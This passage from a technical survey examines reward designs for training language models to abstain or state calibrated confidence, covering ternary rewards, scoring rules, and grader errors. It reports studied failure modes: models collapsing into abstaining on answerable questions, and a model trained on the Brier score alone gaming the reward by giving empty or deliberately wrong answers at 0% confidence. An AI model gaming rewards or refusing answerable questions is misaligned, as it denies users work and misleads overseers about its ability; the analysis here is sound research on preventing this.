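Arora and colleagues found the same weakness in a maze game. A small network with 4 million parameters earned 1 point for reaching a distant goal, c points for reaching a nearby safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. With RLOO and c = 0.1, the network learned to ignore the safe square. At c = 0.2, it kept some ability to reach the goal but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 up, it soon went to the safe square every time. GRPO collapsed in the same way at c = 0.4. A bonus for keeping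 the network's choices varied, another common safeguard, didn't help.

Their logarithmic objective, described in the last section, addresses the vanishing push. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, which cancels the part of the factor that shrinks as answers become rare. In practice, the algorithm divides the credit among the successful samples in a group, so a single success gets a large weight. Across three seeds, the network reached the goal more often and made fewer errors with this objective than with the alternatives they tested, including one that kept adjusting c to a fixed fraction of the current success rate.

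If every sample in a group abstains, the objective gives them all the same weight and the model learns nothing from the group. This may be why the maze results improved with more samples per group, especially when the reward for the safe square was high.

### Raising the penalty in stages

Another approach is to start with a low penalty and raise it as the model improves. The rule in *Honesty Is a Race* is to wait until the model's current success rate makes attempting worthwhile under the harsher payoffs. For abstention, that means raising the penalty to λ only once more than λ/(1 + λ) of the model's answers are right. The GSM8K model reached about 79% under a low penalty, so by this rule its penalty could go up to 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8. Raising it to 9 would have to wait until more than 90% of its answers were right.

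The schedule has been tried only on the logic task. On the harder version of that task, the model was first rewarded only for valid arguments for 200 steps, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. It then trained for 160 steps with payoffs that would have put the original model below break-even. In three seeds, it gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant test problems throughout, and on 78–82% at the end. The original model, trained with the same payoffs from the start, ended at 20–47%.

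On the easier version, one run with a generous first stage stayed at 89% or above after the payoffs became harsher. When the first stage used the lottery, which didn't improve the success rate, the model dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. Improving the success rate first therefore matters, as well as delaying the harsher payoffs. It's reasonable to expect the same for abstention, but this is untested.

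*KARL* also delays the pressure to abstain, and changes the reward as well. It traces over-abstention to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training and always favor abstaining. The remedy is to look at the whole group before rewarding anything:

- If at least one sample is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
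- If no sample is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

In the first stage, some training questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward instead of the new one. With that reward, a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect on training, so the model can improve its answers without being pushed to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give scores per 100 questions.

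| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Ternary reward, λ = 1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | **0.4** |
| *KARL* | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | **26.0** | −7.4 |

Compared with the ternary reward, the two-stage method gives about eight more right answers per 100 questions and five more wrong ones. It therefore scores higher only when the penalty is below 1.5. The break-even penalty is higher on other datasets, at about 2.8 on TriviaQA and 3.4 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

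The method has no λ to set. In a group of eight where the other seven samples all answer, abstaining earns more on average only if the model is less than about 20% likely to be right. That threshold is low for a product where errors have serious consequences. A designer who wants an 80% threshold would have to add some other control.

In the same experiments, a penalty of 1 was already above the critical level for both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, because before training both gave more wrong answers than right ones. Their ratios of right to wrong answers were 0.70 and 0.52. After training with the ternary reward, Llama abstained on 54% of questions. Qwen abstained on 83%, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

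### Adjusting abstentions outside the group average

A designer who wants to reward abstaining more on hard questions than on easy ones could vary the reward according to how many of the group's answers are right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that a higher reward for abstaining also raises the group's average reward, which lowers the advantage of right answers on the questions where they are rare.

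The earlier group of eight has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, with a penalty of 1. One third of the six answers are right. The method sets the adjustment at 1 minus twice that share, which is also one third.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ternary reward | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Add 1/3 to the reward for abstaining | +1.35 | −0.96 | +0.58 |
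| Add 1/3 to the advantage of abstaining | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.63 |

Pan and colleagues use the last version, which does not change the advantages of right and wrong answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions, with eight samples per question and one seed. Their results for Llama suggest that the benefit is small. Putting the adjustment inside the reward lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3% after 20 steps. Putting it outside gave better abstention scores than the ordinary ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would produce. Average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% with the ordinary reward. An adjustment only 30% as strong made both accuracy and abstention much worse, which is hard to explain and suggests that the results vary a lot between runs.

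The adjustment also doesn't prevent a collapse into abstention. If every sample abstains, it has no effect. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, it adds a full point to the advantage of abstaining, and *KARL* identifies these groups as the source of over-abstention. The adjustment changes sign when half the answers are right, so it reinforces a 50% threshold and can't be set to a different one.

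All these methods let the model abstain during training. Che and colleagues would avoid the problem by making the model answer every question, training it to report its confidence, and applying the threshold only afterwards.

### Warning signs in the training logs

Before training starts, a developer can check for the risk that the model will learn to abstain almost always by dividing its right answers by its wrong ones on the training questions. If the planned penalty is higher than this ratio, answering loses points on average, which may lead to that outcome. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's ratio was 24/75, or 0.32, so even a penalty of 1 would have been risky. Che and colleagues make a similar argument about the 33 of 36 models that scored below zero on AA-Omniscience. Training those models with a penalty of 1 would probably push them towards abstention at first, provided that they abstain when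 their confidence falls below a fairly sharp cut-off. Including more questions that the model can answer raises the ratio.

Once training is under way, these signs point to trouble:

- **Reward rises towards zero while coverage falls.** Zero is the score for abstaining on everything. A model that is learning which questions to answer should end up above it. If the payoffs give credit for abstaining, the level to watch for is that credit.
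- **Coverage falls on questions the model knows.** Before training, the developer can set aside questions that the model gets right every time. If it stops answering them but still gets them right when forced to respond, the problem is the decision to answer, not lost knowledge.
- **Most groups contain only abstentions.** The model learns nothing from these groups, and the updates from the reward shrink towards zero.
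- **Answers are disappearing faster than they are improving.** The share of answers that are right should pass λ/(1 + λ) while answers are still common. In the GSM8K runs, about 40 steps separated the run that recovered from those that were close to collapse.
- **Different penalties produce much the same coverage.** This can happen if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, and comparing a short run without the division would help to show whether that is the cause.

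A model can stop answering altogether with little increase in KL, so a low KL is not reassuring. Falling coverage alone doesn't prove that a run has failed, since the logic-puzzle model trained at λ = 10 almost stopped answering easy puzzles before it recovered. Saving copies of the model often, and keeping one from before coverage fell, takes less compute than waiting 6,000 steps to see whether coverage recovers.

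## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Under a ternary reward, a model has to judge how likely its answer is to be right and also decide whether to give it. A developer can separate these jobs by training the model to answer every question and state its confidence as a probability of being right. After deployment, a program compares that probability with a threshold and shows the user either the answer or "I don't know". The repair firm with the part-number assistant could then raise its threshold from 75% to 90% without retraining the model.

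This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so training has to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Exam researchers worked on the same problem sixty years ago.

### Exams that ask students how sure they are

In *Methods for Discriminating Levels of Partial Knowledge Concerning a Test Item* (1965), the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed that examinees give a probability to every option of a multiple-choice question instead of choosing one. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill studied which ways of scoring these probabilities give examinees the highest expected score when they report their true beliefs. Statisticians call these proper scoring rules.

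*Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (Gardner-Medwin) describes a simpler scheme from University College London, now known as certainty-based marking. Students give each answer a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. The last three columns give the average mark for an answer with a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of being right.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
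|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.0 | **0.8** | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −1.5 | 0.3 | **2.1** |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the three levels earn p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6 on average. Level 2 therefore earns more than level 1 when p is above 2/3, and level 3 earns more than level 2 when p is above 4/5. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers who use that online learning platform, gives students the same switching points of 67% and 80%.

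These are the thresholds for penalties of 2 and 4. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds one mark if the answer is right and subtracts two if it is wrong. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds another mark if right and subtracts four more if wrong. Certainty-based marking is therefore the sum of three ternary rewards, with penalties of 0, 2 and 4.

UCL has used the scheme in real exams. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Gardner-Medwin reports in *Dissemination of confidence-based assessment* that the scheme made scores markedly more reliable, meaning that they better predicted how the same students would do on other questions. This makes sense for true/false exams, where half of all blind guesses are right, because a lucky guess at level 1 earns only one mark,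 while a correct answer the student is sure of earns three.

Students seem to have accepted the scheme. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin describes it as popular and readily understood after ten years of use in self-tests and three in exams. The final marks caused trouble because they look low. A student who gets 90% of answers right and always chooses level 3 averages 2.1 marks out of 3, or 70% of the maximum. In *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, Gardner-Medwin treats the marks' low appearance as a problem of perception.

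All this evidence comes from the scheme's main advocate. Better reliability shows that the certainty levels carried information about what students knew, but not that students switched levels at 67% and 80%. Koriat and Goldsmith's students adjusted their thresholds too little when the penalty changed, which is a reason to doubt that the students in this scheme switched at those points.

### Why the Brier score makes honesty pay

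The designer can ask a language model for an exact probability instead of one of three levels. The usual score for this is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the model states a confidence of s, it loses (1 − s)² points when its answer is right and s² points when it is wrong.

The proof that this score is proper takes one line. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average loss is

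p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

Under a squared-error penalty, a model that states confidence s in an answer with probability p of being right loses p(1 − p) + (s − p)² points on average. The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when s equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% loses 0.21 points on average, stating 50% loses 0.25, and stating 100% loses 0.30.

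The gap between the model's confidence and the outcome needs to be squared. If the model lost the unsquared gap, stating 70% for that answer would lose 0.42 points on average and stating 100% would lose only 0.30, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

### Averaging the ternary reward over every threshold

Wu and colleagues showed that the Brier score is closely related to the ternary reward. They had failed to train a model to follow thresholds stated in the prompt, so they had the model state its confidence instead and averaged the reward over every threshold a user might choose.

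The calculation is easiest with payoffs of 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer, which set the threshold at t. A program shows the answer whenever the stated confidence s is at least t, so it shows the answer at every threshold from 0 to s and abstains at the rest. With all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally likely:

1. A right answer earns the average of 1 − t over the thresholds where the program shows it, and 0 elsewhere. This comes to s − s²/2.
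2. A wrong answer earns −t over the same thresholds, which comes to −s²/2.
3. Doubling both gives 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one.
4. Since 2s − s² equals 1 − (1 − s)², the reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss.

(Wu and colleagues start from payoffs of 1, 2t − 1 and −1, which set the same threshold and lead to the same result.)

The derivation also shows why exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward. Suppose a model states 90% for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. At thresholds below 60% or above 90%, the program still makes the right decision. At thresholds between 60% and 90%, it shows an answer it should have withheld. The expected loss from these mistakes, on the doubled scale, adds up to 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the stated confidence and the actual chance. Only a stated confidence of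 60% leads to the right decision at every threshold.

A designer could give some thresholds more weight instead of treating them all as equally likely. The score stays proper as long as every range of thresholds has some weight, so a developer whose customers mostly want thresholds above 80% could give those more weight. The model would then lose more reward for errors in high confidence than for errors in low confidence.

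### Why right answers need their own reward

Step 4 must award a point for a right answer, because a model rewarded only by the Brier score can do better by answering badly on purpose. A model that is 70% sure of its best answer, and says so, loses 0.21 points on average. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing. Kalai and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in calibration scores.

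In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that ordinary training had already made accurate and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect.

With one point added for each right answer, an honest model earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. This rises with p, so the model gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, the other common proper scoring rule, combines less well with a one-point reward. It gives ln s for a right answer and ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, and both are losses. The table shows the average reward for an honest model's best answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0 in every column.

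| Chance that the best answer is right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 1 if right | Logarithmic score plus 1 if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic version, a model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer earns more by being wrong on purpose.

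A right answer can lose more points than a wrong one given with the same stated confidence, s. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward for being right has to cover the largest such difference. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2s, which is never more than 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − s)/s), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1%, 6.9 at 0.1%, and grows without limit as s approaches 0. The logarithmic score can still be used in practice if the program treats any confidence below 1% as 1%, because a reward of 4.6 for each right answer is then enough. Wu and colleagues' averaging method gives exactly this combination of score and reward when most of the weight is on thresholds near 0 and 100%.

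To test the condition, Damani and colleagues gave a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The model could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. With the Brier version, its predictions were right 34% of the time. With the logarithmic version, it answered "−1" with a confidence of 0 on nearly every problem, and its accuracy was zero. The toy task was close to the worst case, because it offered an obvious wrong answer and few chances to be confident. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not cause this collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version.

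One point is also the minimum reward for the Brier score. When a model's success rate p on a hard question rises from 1% to 2%, its average reward, p², rises by only 0.0003. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a reward above 1. With 2 points for a right answer, the same improvement raises the average reward by 0.0103, about 34 times as much.

### Two experiments on factual questions

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the Brier score plus one point for a right answer. The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyzes what might be wrong and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts in two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the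 paragraphs needed to answer, so the model had good reason to be unsure.

On new HotpotQA questions, the RLCR model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The table compares the quality of their confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. "Ranking" is how often a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one (chance would give 50%). The classifier is a second model that estimates whether the ordinary model's answers are right.

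| Test | Error: ordinary | Error: ordinary + classifier | Error: RLCR | Ranking: ordinary | Ranking: ordinary + classifier | Ranking: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37 | 7 | 3 | 50% | 66% | 69% |
| Six other datasets | 46 | 24 | 21 | 50% | 58% | 68% |
| Maths (separate training) | 26 | 10 | 10 | 47% | 78% | 67% |

The ordinary model stated a confidence of 90% or more for nearly everything, so its confidence scores were useless for deciding which answers to show. RLCR made the scores informative, and most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Having the ordinary model write the same kind of analysis reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error rose from 3 to 9 points when it skipped the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

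The 3-point calibration error makes the result look better than it is. Reporting the model's overall accuracy, 62%, as the confidence for every answer would have given no calibration error and an average Brier loss of 0.235. RLCR's loss was 0.21, so its confidence scores gave users only a little more information than its overall accuracy would have. On unfamiliar datasets, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question, totaling more than 100%.

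Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of half a point for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error was 31 percentage points. That isn't surprising, because training had rewarded only its decisions about whether it was more than 50% likely to be right, and the test didn't measure how well it made those decisions.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids deliberately wrong answers in another way. The model first answers a question, and the program then treats that answer as fixed. The model states its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and training rewards only that step. Since the model can't gain by changing its answer, the logarithmic score doesn't encourage wrong answers here, even without a reward for accuracy.

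Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with a reward for accurate confidence cut its calibration error from 35 points to 2, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Its confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones 86% of the time, up from 59%. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations was just as well calibrated but ranked answers less well, at 82%. On medical exam questions, which neither was trained on, the classifier's calibration error was 21 points. The trained model's was 11, down from 45 before training, but its ranking was only 66%.

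An eleven-point confidence scale is too coarse when the penalty for wrong answers is high. The program can show answers with a stated confidence of at least 9, or only those with a 10, but it cannot apply a 95% threshold.

### Wu and colleagues' maths model

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 17,000 maths problems with the averaged reward. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and then on SimpleQA, to see whether a model trained only on maths would also state its confidence accurately on factual questions. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, give scores per 100 questions at a penalty of 1.

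| Test | Model | Accuracy | Ranking | Score if it shows everything | Score if it hides answers below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, ordinary reward | 36% | 79% | −28 | −25 |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 40% | 90% | −21 | 18 |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68% | 71% | 36 | 40 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, before training | 6% | 56% | −88 | −80 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 6% | 70% | −88 | −40 |
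| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 44% | 84% | −12 | 17 |

Before training with the new reward, the model would have done better to abstain on the maths problems than to answer them. Training made it worth using, with no loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the trained model beat GPT-5 at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure is the logarithm of a ratio, the average confidence in right answers divided by the average confidence in wrong ones. The ratio was about 2.2 for their model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 got many more problems right, so it still scored more than twice as high at a penalty of 1.

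The SimpleQA results are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the model's calibration error as on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error was 46 points, which is close to Gemini's 45 and well above Grok-4's 31. The model got 6% of its answers right, so with an error that large, its stated confidence must have averaged around 50%, and it would have been far better calibrated if it had stated 6% for every answer.

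Some of the skill transferred, since the ranking improved from 56% to 70%. The model had partly learned which facts it was more likely to know, but not how rarely it was right. A developer could correct the overall level of confidence by grading a sample of factual answers and adjusting the model's stated confidence to match their accuracy, but no such adjustment would improve the ranking.

Wu and colleagues also tried a source of confidence that takes no extra training. PPO, the training algorithm they used, has a second network that predicts the reward. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, that prediction estimates the chance of being right. On BeyondAIME its calibration error was 6 points, compared with 18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA its error was 67 points, worse than stated confidence, so the network's estimates depended more than stated confidence did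 on the kind of question used in training.

### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues recommend stated confidence for a different reason, to prevent the collapse into constant abstention. A model that must always answer can't abstain, and its incentive to correct its stated confidence stays strong when that confidence is badly wrong. Under the Brier score, the slope of the average reward is 2(p − s), where p is the probability that the answer is right and s is the stated confidence. If a model states 0% for answers that are right 90% of the time, the slope is 1.8, so stating a higher confidence increases the reward.

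They first compared the two approaches in a simulation with a penalty of 4.5. When the simulated model had a good internal signal of what it knew, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. The version trained with abstention answered none. The version that trained its confidence and applied the 82% threshold afterwards answered 44% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

The benefit depends on the score varying across the full range of confidence. When Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, the simulated model got no learning signal in that range. Its confidence drifted to the threshold, and it never earned more than it did with the full score.

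They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mix of hard and easy questions that had made the same model stop answering in their earlier runs. This time it had to answer every question, and its reward was 2 points for a right answer plus the Brier score. Across three seeds, its coverage of the easy questions at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier loss of 0.05.

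These results are strong evidence that mandatory answering prevents the collapse, but weaker evidence for stated confidence, because the models never stated how confident they were. Che and colleagues used a small added component to estimate confidence from the model's internal state. That component had access only to the question, so it estimated whether the model could answer the question, not whether a particular answer was right.

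Having the model write its confidence as a number could bring back part of the problem, because the model samples the digits like any other text. If it almost always wrote 0%, training would include few examples of the reward it gets for writing 80%. Che and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect it to be harmless in practice, since language models usually start out overconfident.

### When training with the penalty worked better

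Mohamadi and colleagues show that training with the penalty and applying a threshold to the model's confidence lead to the same decisions if the model's answers are the same and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. When they compared the two approaches on MATH, their own method, Reinforced Hesitation, which trains with the penalty, did better at every penalty above zero.

For the comparison, they trained one RLCR-style model. At each penalty, it gave only the answers whose stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). The next table shows scores per 100 problems, calculated from their results. The last column shows how their λ = 1 model would score at each penalty.

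| Penalty λ | Threshold | RLCR-style: right | RLCR-style: wrong | RLCR-style: score | Trained with that penalty: score | Trained with λ = 1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 | 11.3 | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 | 7.4 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 | 5.8 | 69 | 74 | 75 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 | 5.8 | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 | 2.6 | 17 | 35 | 25 |

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that learning to state an exact probability uses more of a small model's limited capacity than learning a single decision. The last column supports a related explanation. The λ = 1 model couldn't adjust to the other penalties, yet it beat the RLCR-style model at all of them except zero. It must have been better at picking out its own errors, since it wasn't trained for the thresholds those penalties set.

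Poor calibration explains part of the gap at a penalty of 10. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, so the RLCR-style model hardly ever stated a confidence in that range. Raising it from 83% to 91% hid another 41 answers per 100 problems. About 92% of those were right, just above the threshold, so the model's stated confidence in them was slightly too low. With the 83% threshold, the model would have scored 23 instead of 17, still 12 points behind the model trained for a penalty of 10.

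The comparison has limits that favor Reinforced Hesitation. The team that ran it designed the five specialised models and compared them with a single confidence model. The team also chose the version of each specialised model by its reward on the same problems used for the reported results. There was only one RLCR-style run, so it is unclear whether another would have been better calibrated.

### What would decide between them

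The results of Che and colleagues and of Mohamadi and colleagues are compatible because they used such different questions. On Che and colleagues' mix, answering everything lost points. On MATH, the model trained without a penalty got nearly eight answers right for each one wrong, so answering everything would gain points at every penalty in the table except 10. Reinforced Hesitation therefore faced little risk of collapse on MATH. It collapsed on the logic puzzles at a penalty of 20, but Mohamadi and colleagues report no confidence-trained model for those puzzles.

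A fair experiment would train both kinds of model from the same starting point, with several seeds, on an easy mix of questions and on a mix where answering everything loses points. The confidence models would write out their confidence as a number, and some would get 2 points for a right answer instead of 1. The tester would choose each confidence threshold on a separate set of graded questions, so that numbers that were merely too high or too low would not lower a model's score. The tester would then score every model at several penalties on familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

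If the adjusted thresholds closed the gap on the easy mix, the main problem with stated confidence would be miscalibration, which is easy to fix. If the gap remained, training with the penalty would be making models better at recognizing their own errors, and a developer who knows the penalty in advance should train with it. On the hard mix, Che and colleagues' theory predicts that the models that can abstain will stop answering even the easy questions, while the confidence models will keep answering them. If both kinds of model kept answering the easy questions, the strongest reason for removing abstention from training would no longer hold.

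## Unanswerable questions, long answers and grading errors

Ternary rewards and stated confidence depend on each question having a right answer that a grader can recognize. But some questions have no answer, some replies are too long or vague to be simply right or wrong, and graders make mistakes.

### When abstaining is the right answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks a model how much to give. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a question like this unanswerable because its meaning is clear but the available information doesn't settle the answer. The definition also covers questions with false premises and questions about facts that nobody knows, but not vague questions.

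When a question has no answer, a ternary reward already favors abstaining, since an invented answer loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. But abstaining also earns 0 when an answer exists and the model hasn't retained it, so the model gains nothing by distinguishing the two cases. Because "I don't know" is the correct response to an unanswerable question, it should earn as much there as any other correct response. Under a right-or-wrong reward without this rule, every reply to an unanswerable question earns 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

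Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They made some of the questions by deleting the context from school maths and science problems. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in maths and science, which reasoning training emphasizes. A larger reasoning budget raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones abstain much more.

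Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, in which another model had deleted or blurred a condition. "I don't know" earned 1 point on these problems and 0 on the rest. Trained on this mix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 85% instead of 90%, and its accuracy on a harder set was unchanged. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, abstained on only 4% with the same mix and needed one with 30% unanswerable problems to abstain more often.

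The trained 7-billion-parameter model also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which Song and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had learned the limits of its knowledge. The evidence for that is weak because all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

### Penalizing unnecessary abstention

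A reward for abstaining on unanswerable questions can make a model abstain on answerable ones too. Zhai and colleagues therefore deduct points for that. Suppose abstaining earns r points on an unanswerable question and loses b points on an answerable one, while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the model thinks the question is unanswerable with probability u, and its best answer would otherwise be right with probability q, then:

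- answering earns (1 − u)q on average
- abstaining earns ur − (1 − u)b on average
- abstaining pays better when u/(1 − u) is greater than (q + b)/r.

For a model with q = 50% and r = 1, abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing when u is above 33% if b = 0, above 50% if b = 0.5 and above 60% if b = 1. If the model is certain that the question has an answer, u is zero and the expected reward for guessing is always at least as high as for abstaining. This reward therefore trains a model to notice missing information, but gives it no reason to withhold a doubtful answer to an ordinary question.

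Zhai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each of these three penalties. They set r to 1 if the model also explained correctly what was missing, and to 0.3 if it didn't. A second model checked the explanations during training. The table gives percentages of the answerable and unanswerable questions in their test.

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly |
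|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Penalty of 0 for abstaining | 46.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The penalty reduced unnecessary abstention from 36% to about 20%, but the model also answered more of the unanswerable questions. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 made little further difference.

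As Zhai and colleagues say, their final model, trained with a penalty of 1, maintains the untrained model's performance on answerable questions. But compared with the model trained without unanswerable questions, it gives about ten fewer right answers and ten fewer wrong ones per 100, so on answerable questions the extra caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about a point.

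The best penalty for abstaining depends on what share of users' questions have no answer. Suppose every error loses a point, and abstaining earns a point on unanswerable questions and nothing on answerable ones. Based on the table, the model trained with no penalty scores higher than the one trained with a penalty of 1 if more than about 18% of questions are unanswerable.

### How grading errors move the threshold

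Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers at rate f and rejects right ones at rate g. The arithmetic is simplest with payoffs of 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects and t for abstaining, which set the confidence threshold at t when the grader makes no mistakes. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g).

Answering pays when this is greater than t. If the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so that 1 − f − g is positive, that means

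p > (t − f)/(1 − f − g).

With t = 0.75, f = 0.1 and g = 0, the threshold falls to 0.65/0.9, or 72%. With f = 0 and g = 0.1, it rises to 0.75/0.9, or 83%. Rejecting right answers has the larger effect because, near a 75% threshold, right answers are three times as common as wrong ones, so the grader has more of them to misjudge. The two errors cancel out when f = λg. At a penalty of 3, a grader could accept 30% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones without moving the threshold.

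Real graders make enough mistakes for this to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports error rates for a rule-based checker and a language-model grader on 500 competition maths problems. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measures errors on factual questions. In its pilot study, exact matching against a list of reference answers rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Paraphrases and incomplete lists caused many of the mistaken rejections. In the table, "none" means that no level of confidence would make answering worthwhile.

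| Grader | f | g | Threshold meant to be 50% | Meant to be 75% | Meant to be 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: rules | 0% | 10.4% | 56% | 84% | none |
| Maths: language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 33% | 82% | none |
| Facts: exact match | 0% | 42% | 86% | none | none |
| Facts: language model with reference answers | 2.7% | 19.8% | 61% | 93% | none |
| Facts: Feng and colleagues' grader | 7.3% | 8.2% | 51% | 80% | 98% |

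(The last grader gives partial credit, so its f is the average score for a wrong answer and its g is the average shortfall for a right one. The formula works the same way.)

At a 90% threshold, always abstaining would be the best policy under four of the five graders, even for a model that knew every answer. So if a model stops answering under a high penalty, a developer should check the grader before blaming the training algorithm.

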